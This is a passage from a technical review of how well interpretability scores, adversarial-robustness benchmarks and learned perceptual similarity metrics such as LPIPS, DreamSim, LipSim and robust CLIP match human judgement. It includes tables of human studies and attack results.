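The 12 disagreements would lower $r$ only to 0.98 if $\sigma$ were 0.2, but to about 0.75 if $\sigma$ were 0.06, which is slightly less than one passage in 15. The second case is plausible because four of the five designs had average scores above 0.9, which leaves little room for variation. The high match rate shows that GPT-5-mini can replace a person for a single prediction, but ranking features depends on the correlation. With only 30 features, a correlation of 0.74 has a confidence interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.87.

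### Proposed repairs

Chen proposes that researchers report every score next to the best score that any rule can achieve on the same items without the explanation. Call that best score $S_G$. A score counts as evidence about an explanation $e$ only if

$$\text{score}(e) > S_G \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score}(\tilde e) \le S_G$$

where $\tilde e$ is a shuffled explanation. The stored fuzzing runs fail, because 0.838 is below 0.969. On the items with matched marks, the known rules fall to about 0.5 and Llama's score stays near 0.86, so it meets the first condition. The weakness of the proposal is that $S_G$ includes only the rules somebody has thought of. Passing means that a score has beaten the known shortcuts, and a new one could still turn up.

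It is better to remove the shortcuts when building the items. Chen recommends giving inactive passages the same patterns of marks as activating ones, and cutting passages at random points instead of around the strongest activation. For simulation, researchers should also report how well the scorer ranks tokens within a passage separately from how well it distinguishes active passages from inactive ones. Jev's 0.331 consisted of 0.285 from within passages and 0.045 from between them, so it mostly found the right words. But 0.027 of its 0.037 lead over GPT-4's simulator on OpenAI's data came from between passages.

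Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. want random baselines to become routine. These take little effort, but researchers have to match the baseline to the claim. They should use a random encoder to test whether an SAE's features are unusually easy to describe, a random network to test whether the features reflect something the trained network learned, and a random decoder to test claims about what the features do to the output.

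Noise is the easiest problem to fix. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* offers a stability check and a list of pipeline details that every paper should report, so that readers don't mistake a different draw of passages for a better SAE. Averaging over several runs lowers Chanin's threshold. Scoring the same 1,000 features each time cut the standard deviation of the automated interpretability score from 0.004 to 0.002. That only works for repeated tests of one SAE, since two SAEs don't have the same features. Chanin calls for a feature selection method that carries over from one training run to another.

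These repairs would make the scores cleaner and steadier, but they wouldn't show that the scores match human judgements. Showing that would require larger human studies, with features from the whole range of scores. With 300 features instead of 30, the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.74 would shrink to about 0.68 to 0.79. At Jin and colleagues' rate of 15 predictions per feature, each annotator would have to make 4,500 predictions.

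## Why is robustness hard to define in human terms?

Automated interpretability scores replace a person who reads explanations. Robustness researchers need to replace a person who looks at an altered picture and decides whether it still shows the same thing. They mostly use a formula for the size of the alteration. To make an image classifier robust, they usually try to solve this problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 8/255} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

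Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters, and $L$ the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner part describes an attacker who picks the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most without altering any pixel value by more than 8/255. The outer part describes a defender who adjusts the parameters to keep the average loss low on the altered images.

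A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255. Under the limit, the attacker can raise or lower each of these 3,072 values by up to 8 steps. Nobody can find the worst change exactly, so researchers approximate it. Bartoldson and colleagues start from a small random change, work out whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss, and move it 2 steps in that direction. If a value ends up more than 8 steps from the original, they move it back to 8 steps away. They repeat the adjustment ten times for every training image.

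The formula compares every answer with $y$, the label of the original image, so it assumes that no change within the limit alters what a person would see in the picture.

### Equal distances that look different

The L-infinity norm belongs to the family of Lp norms, which combine the changes to all the pixel values into one number:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

With $p=2$, the $L_p$ distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and as $p$ grows it approaches the largest single change (L-infinity). Researchers also count L0, the number of values that changed, as part of this family. According to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), early work chose the L-infinity norm because digital cameras round off very small differences in brightness. The paper calls this choice "reasonable but arbitrary", since people also notice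 how many pixels have changed.

Goodfellow (2018) gives another reason in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Measured by L0, L1 or L2 distance, a digit can be closer to a digit of another class than to a noisy copy of itself. The L-infinity norm does better in this example, because even a similar-looking 7 and 9 differ by almost the full brightness range at some pixel.

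But the L-infinity norm is a poor measure of how visible a movement is. If a CIFAR-sized picture with a black left half and a white right half shifts one pixel to the right, one column turns from white to black. The largest change is then the full brightness range, about 32 times the usual limit, though hardly anyone would notice the shift. A speckle that changes every value in the picture by 8 steps stays within the limit.

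| Change to the picture | Values changed (L0) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by one pixel | 96 | 9.8 | 1 |
| Speckle of 8 steps everywhere | 3,072 | 1.7 | 0.03 |

The same is true of real photographs. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) describes images of a dog and a horse that a network classified as a cat and a truck after a slight shift or rotation. In both cases, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 pixel values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) points out that training against L-infinity changes does not remove this weakness, and that some attacks, such as fake eyeglasses and stickers, are hard to describe mathematically at all.

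Two changes of the same L2 size can also look very different to people. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, then added random noise of the same L2 size to the original photograph. The noise was imperceptible. A classifier should ignore the noise and react to the pineapple, but any L2 limit either allows both changes or excludes both.

A better norm would not help. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, observe that people's ability to detect a change depends on the image. The same speckle stands out against a clear sky and disappears in grass, but any norm gives it the same size in both places because a norm measures only the change. They also point out that the size limit is as arbitrary as the norm. They suggest reporting a curve that shows, for every limit $\varepsilon$, the share of images on which some change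 of size $\varepsilon$ or less makes the classifier wrong. Researchers then don't have to pick a single limit, but they still have to choose the norm. Others have tried to fit the distance measure itself to human judgements.

Göpfert and colleagues still defend Lp norms as a starting point, because people often cannot see changes that are small in such a norm. A classifier that fails on invisible changes isn't robust in human terms. This defence works only if the limit on the size of a change is low enough that changes within it don't alter the picture's meaning.

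### Small changes that people do notice

Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 people. One group labelled ordinary images, a second labelled images altered to fool a network, and a third labelled images altered by a similar amount but designed to fool people as well. For the digits, a member of the team made the third set by hand in a photo editor. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, a program searched for changes that fooled the network and made the image as different as possible according to SSIM, a formula for perceived image quality.

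| Norm and size of change | Ordinary images | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: under 5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2: 6 (photographs) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity: 0.1 (photographs) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages show how often people gave the original label. People clearly see a difference between the last two columns that a norm does not measure. Sharif and colleagues conclude that a small Lp distance is neither necessary for two images to look alike, as the shifted dog shows, nor sufficient, as the third group's answers show.

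The study is weaker evidence against the limits researchers now use, because its changes were much larger. Its L-infinity change of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual limit, and its L2 change of 6 is twelve times the 0.5 that is common for CIFAR-10. Sharif and colleagues accept that people might not be fooled at lower limits, but they warn that a lower limit may also rule out attacks that people would miss.

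Combining several measures doesn't easily solve the problem either. Suppose we count two images as similar if they differ by a small rotation or by a small Lp distance. This rule covers the rotated dog, but it still accepts every misleading image that the Lp distance accepted. If we require both conditions instead, the rule rejects even more images that people would call similar.

### Models that ignore too much

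If the limit is too generous, training can make a classifier keep its answer even when the picture now shows something else, which Tramèr and colleagues call excessive invariance. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already argued that protecting a classifier against the opposite failure, changing its answer when nothing relevant has changed, can increase excessive invariance.

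A classifier can fail by changing its label when people wouldn't, or by keeping it when they would, and no single limit on the size of changes used in training prevents both. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that turns a picture into one of another class. Because the norm used to measure size doesn't match human judgement, some larger change, such as a shift, leaves the class the same. If the training limit is below $\varepsilon^*$, training doesn't prevent the classifier from misreading the shifted picture. If the limit is above $\varepsilon^*$, training teaches the classifier to keep the old label for a picture that people would now label differently.

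Tramèr and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by altering MNIST digits so that people would read them as other digits. Their program took a digit, found the most similar digit of another class after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it within a limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand for each norm. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. With an L-infinity limit of 0.4, the program's edits changed the label people gave in 37% of cases, and the hand-made edits did so in 88%.

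On the 37 digits that the program had changed successfully, an unprotected network agreed with people's new label 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a network that scores 60% on the standard robustness test at this limit, agreed only 8% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with limits from 0 to 0.4. The larger the limit, the less often the networks agreed with people on the changed digits, and even those with a limit below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the unprotected network did.

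One network's developers had proved that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 could make the network give a wrong answer. On the program's 100 altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only about 60% of the time. On the hand-made ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, and for many of these digits the answer should have changed.

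Such a network doesn't do badly on ordinary digits. MNIST digits are centred and upright, so the collection may contain nothing like the in-between shapes that reveal the problem. A network can also rely on clues that survive large changes. For example, a certain number of bright pixels is fairly typical of an 8 in this collection, but it doesn't make a shape an 8. Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data made networks agree with people more often, though still less often than the unprotected network did.

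A limit of 0.4 is about 13 times the 8/255 limit for CIFAR-10, so these results don't show that 8/255 is too large for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that 32/255, which some defences were designed to withstand, was too large, because changes of that size can turn one CIFAR-10 class into another.

### How many benchmark images still fit their labels?

Bartoldson and colleagues set out to learn why classifiers did so badly on this benchmark, and provided the first substantial evidence on the 8/255 limit itself. They trained a large network on real images and 300 million artificial ones. It correctly labelled 93.68% of ordinary test photographs, but only 73.71% after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, altered them within that limit.

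To find out whether more computing power would close the gap, they trained many networks of different sizes and fitted a scaling law, which predicts the loss from the number of parameters $N$ and training images $D$. For artificial images of perfect quality, one version is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

The first two terms shrink towards zero as $N$ and $D$ grow, but the loss never falls below 0.48. Converting the loss $L$ to accuracy with the straight line $1.2575 - 0.7496 \times L$ gives a plateau of about 90%. Even reaching human performance would take roughly $10^{30}$ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

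To check whether the remaining errors were really errors, three people and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the best network had got wrong, and marked their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed which object the image showed.

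On average, the people gave the original label for about 64% of the 2,629 images. If they would also have labelled the other 7,371 test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to $7371/9273$, or 79.49%, and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

The human figures are rough. The three people were members of the research team, a small and unusual sample. They labelled only the images that the network had got wrong, and any mistakes on the rest would lower the 90.46%. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the same 2,629 photographs before the attack, so some of their errors came from small, blurry pictures. The 727 invalid images make up about 7% of the test set, which is probably a better estimate of the attack's damage than the 10% that people got wrong overall.

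The close match with the scaling law also depends on which version of the law is used. Another version, fitted to more of the data, has a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48. On the same straight line, a loss of 0.52 corresponds to a plateau of about 87%. Both versions support a ceiling well below 100%, but they don't locate it precisely enough to confirm the human estimate.

A further problem is that nobody checked the images that the network got right. Some of these may also have come to show a different object, in which case the network was marked correct for keeping a label that no longer fitted. Tramèr and colleagues found this failure with digits. Removing invalid images only from the network's mistakes can only raise its score, so 79.49% may be too high.

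Progress on the benchmark has been slow since then. In April 2026, RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this test, still ranked the 73.71% network first, although *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) had reported 74.97% with a different type of network. A modified version of Bartoldson and colleagues' network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but a different attack reduced this to 73.10%. Every such score is an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it. Goodfellow warns that some defences only hide the information an attacker uses to search for inputs that fool the classifier, without making its decisions any more secure.

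If about 7% of the altered images no longer fit their labels, a gain of one point is hard to interpret. The network may have become better at ignoring speckle, or it may be giving the original label more often to images that no longer fit it.

### When the altered image fools people

People may seem an odd standard for robustness, since some altered images fool them too. Mistakes made in a hurry are not a serious problem, because the standard is careful judgement, and Elsayed and colleagues (2018) found that people generally read such images correctly when they had enough time. A later study, which Bartoldson and colleagues also discuss, raises a harder problem. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) attacked networks trained for robustness, making small L2 changes to detailed photographs, and the resulting images could mislead people even when they had extra time.

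If careful viewers see a bird in an altered picture of a dog, a classifier that answers "bird" agrees with them, but the benchmark marks that answer wrong because it uses the original label.

If a photograph of a dog has been altered so much that people can't see the dog, researchers could still treat "dog" as the correct label, since a dog was in front of the camera. This makes sense for a security system, where someone has tampered with a real photograph and the original object matters. But it requires the classifier to recover information that people can't find in the image, which is a different goal from seeing as people do. A benchmark should state which of these two abilities it measures.

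The problem may also grow as classifiers improve. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on more robust networks fool people more easily. To change such a network's answer, an attacker probably has to alter the shapes and textures that people also rely on. Attacks on a better network would then produce more invalid images, and two networks with the same true ability could get different scores because the attack produced different images for each.

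Comparing people's robustness with a network's is unfair to the network in one respect, because an attacker can calculate which change to an image is most likely to make a network misclassify it, and nobody can do this for a person. The people in Bartoldson and colleagues' study saw images designed to fool a network, so their score of 90.46% doesn't show how well they would do against an attack aimed at them, which is unknown.

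### Testing without a distance

Another approach starts with questions that people find easy and checks whether a language model answers them consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four questions, many with pictures. One question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each group has an original question and three variants, which might rename a person, reorder the sentences or rearrange the picture. The test involves no attacker, unlike tests of whether someone can talk a chatbot into a harmful answer.

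The variants keep the skill and the difficulty the same but may change the right answer, so a model can fail by reacting too little to a change as well as too much. In 8% of the wrong answers, models did something like reacting too little. For instance, they gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle after the researchers had altered its key condition, or they accepted a false premise.

Each model answered every question six times. If it was right $c_j$ times on question $j$, the group's reliability score is

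$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

The reliability score for a group of four questions is the chance that four answers drawn at random for each question, 16 in all, are all correct. Suppose a model is right all six times on three questions and five times out of six on the fourth. Then 23 of its 24 answers are correct, or 96%, but its reliability score for the group is $5/15$, or 33%.

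The five most reliable models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their reliability scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. All five could answer at least one question in every group. Small differences on a single try became large differences in reliability. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on reliability.

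Some of this drop comes from the scoring, since any test gets harder when all 16 answers must be right. The pattern of failures is more informative. Among the twelve best models, most groups with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions together produced only 11. Reviewers had checked that all four followed the same logic, so the models were failing because of a difference that people considered irrelevant, and showing this did not require a norm.

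Here too, most wrong answers (73%) came from errors of visual perception, and longer reasoning did little to prevent them. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high instead of low effort, its reliability rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks.

The human evidence behind the test is weaker than its name suggests. Four people tried each original question without tools, and Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least three of them solved it. Even on these questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' score on a single try. They were not asked to answer the variants or to answer the same question again, so there is no human reliability score to compare with the 85.8%. Reviewers attributed the errors to slips rather than unclear questions, but slips also lower a model's score on a reliability test.

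Models also tended to do better on the types of question that people found harder. Across 19 types, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, where models struggled. Part of this pattern may come from how Kelly and colleagues selected questions, because they kept only those that at least one of a panel of models had failed. However, 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the selection did not target most of them directly. Because of the selection, the scores also don't show how often models fail on everyday questions.

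Defining robustness without a distance takes a lot of human work. Reviewers had to decide whether each variant kept the same logic and had a clear answer, and they discarded 115 of the 251 groups that had passed the test with people. The result also covers only the variants that somebody wrote, so a model could get every question in Humanity's First Exam right and still fail on a fifth version that nobody had thought of. Under the min-max formula, an attacker at least searches for the worst change within the limit.

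## Can human perception be learned and used as a distance?

Hand-written variants of questions can test a model, but they don't define a space of changes that an attacker can search or a defender can train against. Both tasks require a distance that a computer can calculate millions of times. Some researchers have therefore kept the min-max formula but replaced the Lp norm with a perceptual metric, a distance fitted to people's judgements of similarity.

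### From people's choices to a formula

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) built the best-known perceptual metric, LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), from 484,000 human choices. They cut 64 × 64 pixel patches from photographs, distorted each patch in two ways, for example by blurring it or shifting its colours, and asked crowd workers which version was closer to the original. They used small patches because people can compare whole pictures in too many respects. For example, a red circle resembles a red square in colour and a blue circle in shape, so people could reasonably choose either as the closer match.

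The formula for the distance between a patch $x$ and a distorted version $x_0$ is

$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{N_l} \sum_{i=1}^{N_l} \sum_{c} \big(w_{lc}\,(u_{lic} - v_{lic})\big)^2$$

To calculate it, a program runs both patches through an image classifier, such as AlexNet, and records the activity in several layers. At each position $i$ of layer $l$, the activity is a list with one number per channel $c$. The program rescales each list to length 1, so that only the pattern of activity counts, not its strength. This gives $u$ for the original patch and $v$ for the distorted one. The program subtracts one list from the other, multiplies each channel's difference by that channel's weight $w_{lc}$, squares the results and adds them up. It then averages over the $N_l$ positions in the layer and sums over the layers.

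Only the weights, of which AlexNet has 1,152, come from people's choices. During fitting, a small extra network turns the two distances, $d(x,x_0)$ and $d(x,x_1)$, into a probability that people will choose one version over the other. The weights are adjusted to make the choices people made more probable. They can't become negative, because a larger difference in a channel should not reduce the distance between two patches. About half of the weights end up at zero.

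Most of LPIPS's advantage comes from the classifier and very little from the fitting. Straight-line distance between pixels (L2) agrees with 63.2% of people's choices, and a network with random parameters does hardly better, at 64.3%. AlexNet with all weights equal reaches 68.9%, and the fitted weights raise this to 69.8%. When Zhang and colleagues let the whole network adjust to people's choices, agreement rose from 78.7% to 80.6% on the kinds of distortion it had trained on, but fell from 65.3% to 64.3% on the output of real image-processing programs.

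An agreement of 69.8% is better than it sounds because people often disagree with one another on this task. Zhang and colleagues put human consistency at 73.9%, using the formula $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the share of five people who chose one version. This formula counts each person as agreeing with themselves, so five people who all guessed would score 60% on average. Excluding self-agreement lowers human consistency to about 67%, so LPIPS predicts a person's choice slightly better than another person's choice does. This is possible because a metric can match the majority's choice every time, and one that did would score higher than LPIPS.

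### DreamSim and the NIGHTS images

LPIPS compares small patches, so it is poor at judging pose, layout or the number of objects. In *DreamSim*, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare whole images instead. They used an image generator to make 100,000 sets of three pictures from prompts such as "An image of a" followed by a category, and asked people which of two pictures was more like the third. Over ten rounds of voting, they dropped every set on which anyone disagreed. The remaining 20,019 sets, each with at least six unanimous votes, form the NIGHTS dataset. The votes cost less than $5,000.

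DreamSim runs an image through three large networks, DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, and joins their outputs into one long list $f(x)$. The distance between two images is $1 - \cos(f(x), f(x'))$, which is zero when the lists point in the same direction. Fu and colleagues then tuned under 1% of each network's parameters to reduce the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.05 - (d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{chosen}})\big)$$

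Here $d_{\text{chosen}}$ is the distance from the reference to the picture people chose, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the one they rejected. The loss is zero when the chosen picture is closer by at least 0.05.

| Metric | Agreement on patches | Agreement on NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance (L2) | 63.2% | 57.1% |
| SSIM | 63.1% | 57.3% |
| LPIPS | 69.8% | 70.7% |
| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, untuned | not given | 90.8% |
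| DreamSim | similar to LPIPS | 96.2% |

Scores in the two columns are not directly comparable, because NIGHTS contains only sets with unanimous votes. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) reports that LPIPS's agreement rises from 69.8% on all the patches to 92.4% on the third of them where all five people agreed. So DreamSim's 96.2% is a score on easy cases. The comparison within the NIGHTS column is fair, and DreamSim scores far higher than LPIPS there.

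People also judge similarity in more than one way. Tuning on NIGHTS improved agreement with people on the patches but reduced it on THINGS, a dataset in which people judge which of three objects is the odd one out. Fu and colleagues suggest that people who judge quickly go by appearance more than by category. A metric that captures judgements of appearance will be somewhat worse at capturing judgements of category.

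A third judgement, whether people can see any difference at all, is the relevant one for limiting attacks. Zhang and colleagues tested this by showing people two image patches for one second each and asking whether they were the same. Networks that predicted people's choices well also predicted which patches people would confuse (the correlation across networks was 0.93). This gives some reason to use a metric learned from one task for the other, but it doesn't establish the distance at which a change becomes visible.

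### A perceptual limit on attacks

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the Lp limit with a limit on LPIPS distance. They used the version with equal weights, which costs about one point of agreement and needs no human data. If $\phi(x)$ is the rescaled activity of all the layers joined into one list, an altered image $\tilde x$ counts as an adversarial example when the classifier gets it wrong and

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde x)\|_2 \le \epsilon$$

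Finding such images is harder than under an L-infinity limit, where a program can simply move any pixel that has gone too far back to the edge. The strongest of their attacks uses a penalty instead:

$$\max_{\tilde x}\; L(f(\tilde x), y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \|\phi(\tilde x) - \phi(x)\|_2 - \epsilon\big)$$

The first term rewards changes that mislead the classifier. The second is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. The program adjusts $\lambda$ until it finds a misleading image within the limit. This attack reduced the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs from 100 classes.

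They then trained a classifier on images from a faster version of the attack and tested it against five other attacks: L-infinity changes, L2 changes, small shifts of pixels, recolouring, and changes to the image's JPEG compression. A photograph counted as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five. A classifier trained against L-infinity changes did so for 0.5% of photographs, one trained against L2 changes for 12.3%, and the perceptually trained one for 32.5%, although it had trained on none of the five. The perceptual defence therefore carried over to other attacks far better than the older defences did, but at least one attack still succeeded on about two thirds of the photographs.

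A single limit on LPIPS distance makes sense only if a given distance is about equally visible for every kind of change. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this by having crowd workers judge how visible seven types of attack were, each at several strengths. LPIPS distance tracked these judgements well across all the types, which is the best evidence for using it as a limit. However, all seven attacks were designed to mislead a classifier, and none was designed to produce a large LPIPS distance with a change that nobody can see.

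### Changes that fool the metric

LPIPS and DreamSim are neural networks, so they can be vulnerable to the same small adversarial changes that researchers want to use them to measure. An attacker can search for the small change to an image that most alters the metric's internal activity. Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) did this in *R-LPIPS* for the ImageNet-100 validation photographs, changing no pixel value by more than 0.05. Nearly every altered photograph had an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from its original, a difference they expected people to notice, based on Laidlaw and colleagues' results. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible but did not test this with people. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.05 is about 13/255, which is above the standard limit of 8/255, so some viewers might well notice the changes.

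This failure leaves a gap in the perceptual defence. An image that people can't tell from the original, but that LPIPS places far away, lies outside the LPIPS limit. Training only within the limit leaves out such images, and tests within the same limit won't reveal the problem.

Ghildyal and Liu measured how easily an attack can reverse a metric's choice. They took 12,227 of Zhang and colleagues' patches on which all five people had agreed, and altered the version that the metric rated closer to make it rate the other one closer instead. One attack could change every pixel value by up to about 4/255, and another could change a single pixel by any amount. The last two columns show the share of choices reversed, counting only those that matched people's choices before the attack.

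| Metric | Agreement before attack | Reversed by small changes | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance (L2) | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS (with AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |

After the first attack, LPIPS still agreed with people on only about 20% of all the patches, compared with about 61% for plain pixel distance, even though LPIPS matched people better under ordinary conditions. A metric that matches people better isn't always weaker under attack. DISTS, another learned metric, matched people about as well as LPIPS and withstood the small changes better than pixel distance did, but it did badly against changes to one pixel.

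An attacker doesn't need to know which metric is in use. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 altered patches that fooled LPIPS and tried them on 18 other metrics or versions of LPIPS. Their strongest combination of attacks reversed between 10% and 43% of the choices each metric had got right. It reversed 33% for *E-LPIPS* (2019), which averages LPIPS over many random transformations of the images to make it harder to fool. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were invisible, so they too didn't test this with ordinary viewers.

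DreamSim does no better. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) altered the reference images in NIGHTS and measured how often DreamSim still matched people's judgements.

| L2 size of change | DreamSim | LipSim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 85.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.3% | 82.9% |
| 1.0 | 16.7% | 79.8% |
| 2.0 | 0.9% | 72.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.9% | 61.8% |

DreamSim takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, or about 150,000 values. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over these values, moves each one by about a third of one brightness step out of 255, and a change of size 2.0 moves each by 1.3 steps. People are very unlikely to see the smaller change, but it was enough to bring DreamSim below the 50% that guessing would achieve.

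### Making the metric itself robust

The most direct repair is to train the metric on attacked images, as R-LPIPS does for the LPIPS weights. At each training step, an attacker alters one of the two distorted patches to make the metric predict people's choice wrongly, and training updates the weights to correct the prediction. Averaged over six kinds of patch, agreement with people's choices is 69.8% for LPIPS and 69.2% for R-LPIPS without an attack. When an attacker can alter one patch by up to 8/255, agreement falls to 59.9% for LPIPS and 62.4% for R-LPIPS. The training therefore recovers only about a quarter of the agreement lost to the attack, probably because it changes only the weights and leaves the underlying network as fragile as before.

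Even these figures probably overstate how robust both metrics are. Ghildyal and Liu reversed most of LPIPS's choices with changes about half as large, which suggests that the attack in the *R-LPIPS* study was weak.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS to set the limit in attacks on Laidlaw and colleagues' defence. On CIFAR-10, one of the defended classifiers kept 9.8% accuracy against the strongest attack under the LPIPS limit and 0.2% under the R-LPIPS limit. Both limits were set at 0.5, but R-LPIPS gives much smaller distances to attacked images, so the same number may have allowed larger changes. The drop in accuracy therefore does not prove the gap described above. A fair comparison would first have people match the two limits by how visible the changes are.

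LipSim offers a mathematical guarantee. Its network is built so that its output can never move further than its input, a property called being 1-Lipschitz:

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_2$$

The outputs also have length 1. Suppose picture $A$ is closer to the reference $x$ than picture $B$ is, and let $M = d(x,B) - d(x,A)$ be the metric's margin. With distances of the form $1 - \cos$, this margin equals the inner product of $f(x)$ and $f(A) - f(B)$. A change $\delta$ to the reference can then reduce it by at most $\|\delta\|_2 \cdot \|f(A) - f(B)\|_2$, so the choice cannot change as long as $\delta$ is smaller than

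$$R = \frac{M}{\|f(A) - f(B)\|_2}$$

For example, if the distances to $A$ and $B$ are 0.20 and 0.35, and $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ are 0.5 apart, then $R = 0.15/0.5 = 0.30$. No attack with an L2 norm below 0.30 can reverse the choice of $A$ over $B$.

To train LipSim, Ghazanfari and colleagues had the restricted network imitate DreamSim's outputs and then tuned it on NIGHTS. The restriction lowers agreement with people from 96.2% to 85.6%. The guarantee is also much weaker than the performance they observed. They could prove that 62.9% of the choices were right and would stay the same under any change up to 36/255, or 0.14, but for changes up to 108/255 the figure was only 11.2%. Training for a larger margin raised the second figure to 23.5% but lowered ordinary agreement to 82.9%. Like any guarantee for an L2 distance, this one has the limits of Lp norms and doesn't usefully cover a small shift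 of the whole picture.

The third repair starts further back, with the network that supplies the features. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, took CLIP and trained it so that its output for an attacked image stays close to the original network's output for the clean one:

$$\min_\phi \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x) - \phi(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

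They then used the network as a metric, with and without tuning on NIGHTS, and compared it with the earlier metrics by attacking the reference images.

| Metric | Agreement on NIGHTS | Under L-infinity attack (4/255) | Under L2 attack (3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim, larger margin | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
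| Robust CLIP | 90.6% | 74.3% | 66.1% |
| Robust CLIP, tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% |

Robust training raised agreement with people here from 87.2% to 90.6%, although it usually makes a network worse on ordinary images. Croce and colleagues saw gains for every CLIP and DINO network they tried. They suggest that the training suppresses features that mean nothing to people and strengthens those that do, such as shape. This fits the earlier finding that people learned more from synthetic pictures about a network trained to resist adversarial examples than about its ordinary counterpart. After both versions were tuned on NIGHTS, the robust one lost its advantage on ordinary images but stayed robust.

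Unlike LipSim, robust CLIP has no guarantee, so a better attack could lower its scores. Croce and colleagues ran longer attacks and one that needs no access to the network's internals, but neither changed the conclusion. On current evidence, robust CLIP is clearly the best of the three repairs, since its agreement is less than one point below DreamSim's.

Agreement with people on NIGHTS is only a proxy for usefulness, as another of their experiments shows. They used each metric to detect sexually explicit images by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. DreamSim recognised 95.6% of explicit images, but only 5.4% after an attack of up to 8/255. Robust CLIP recognised 92.2% before the attack and 75.0% after it. Tuning Robust CLIP on NIGHTS had raised its agreement with people by almost five points, but it reduced the detection of unaltered explicit images to 85.0% and of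 unaltered harmless ones from 88.6% to 78.4%. It did help slightly against attacks on explicit images. The tuned metric had apparently become too specialised to the choices in NIGHTS.

### Interpretability scores that depend on DreamSim

The Machine Interpretability Score uses DreamSim to decide which query image looks more like a unit's reference images, so a weakness found in robustness research may also affect this measure of interpretability. This is an inference, because none of these studies attacked the score itself.

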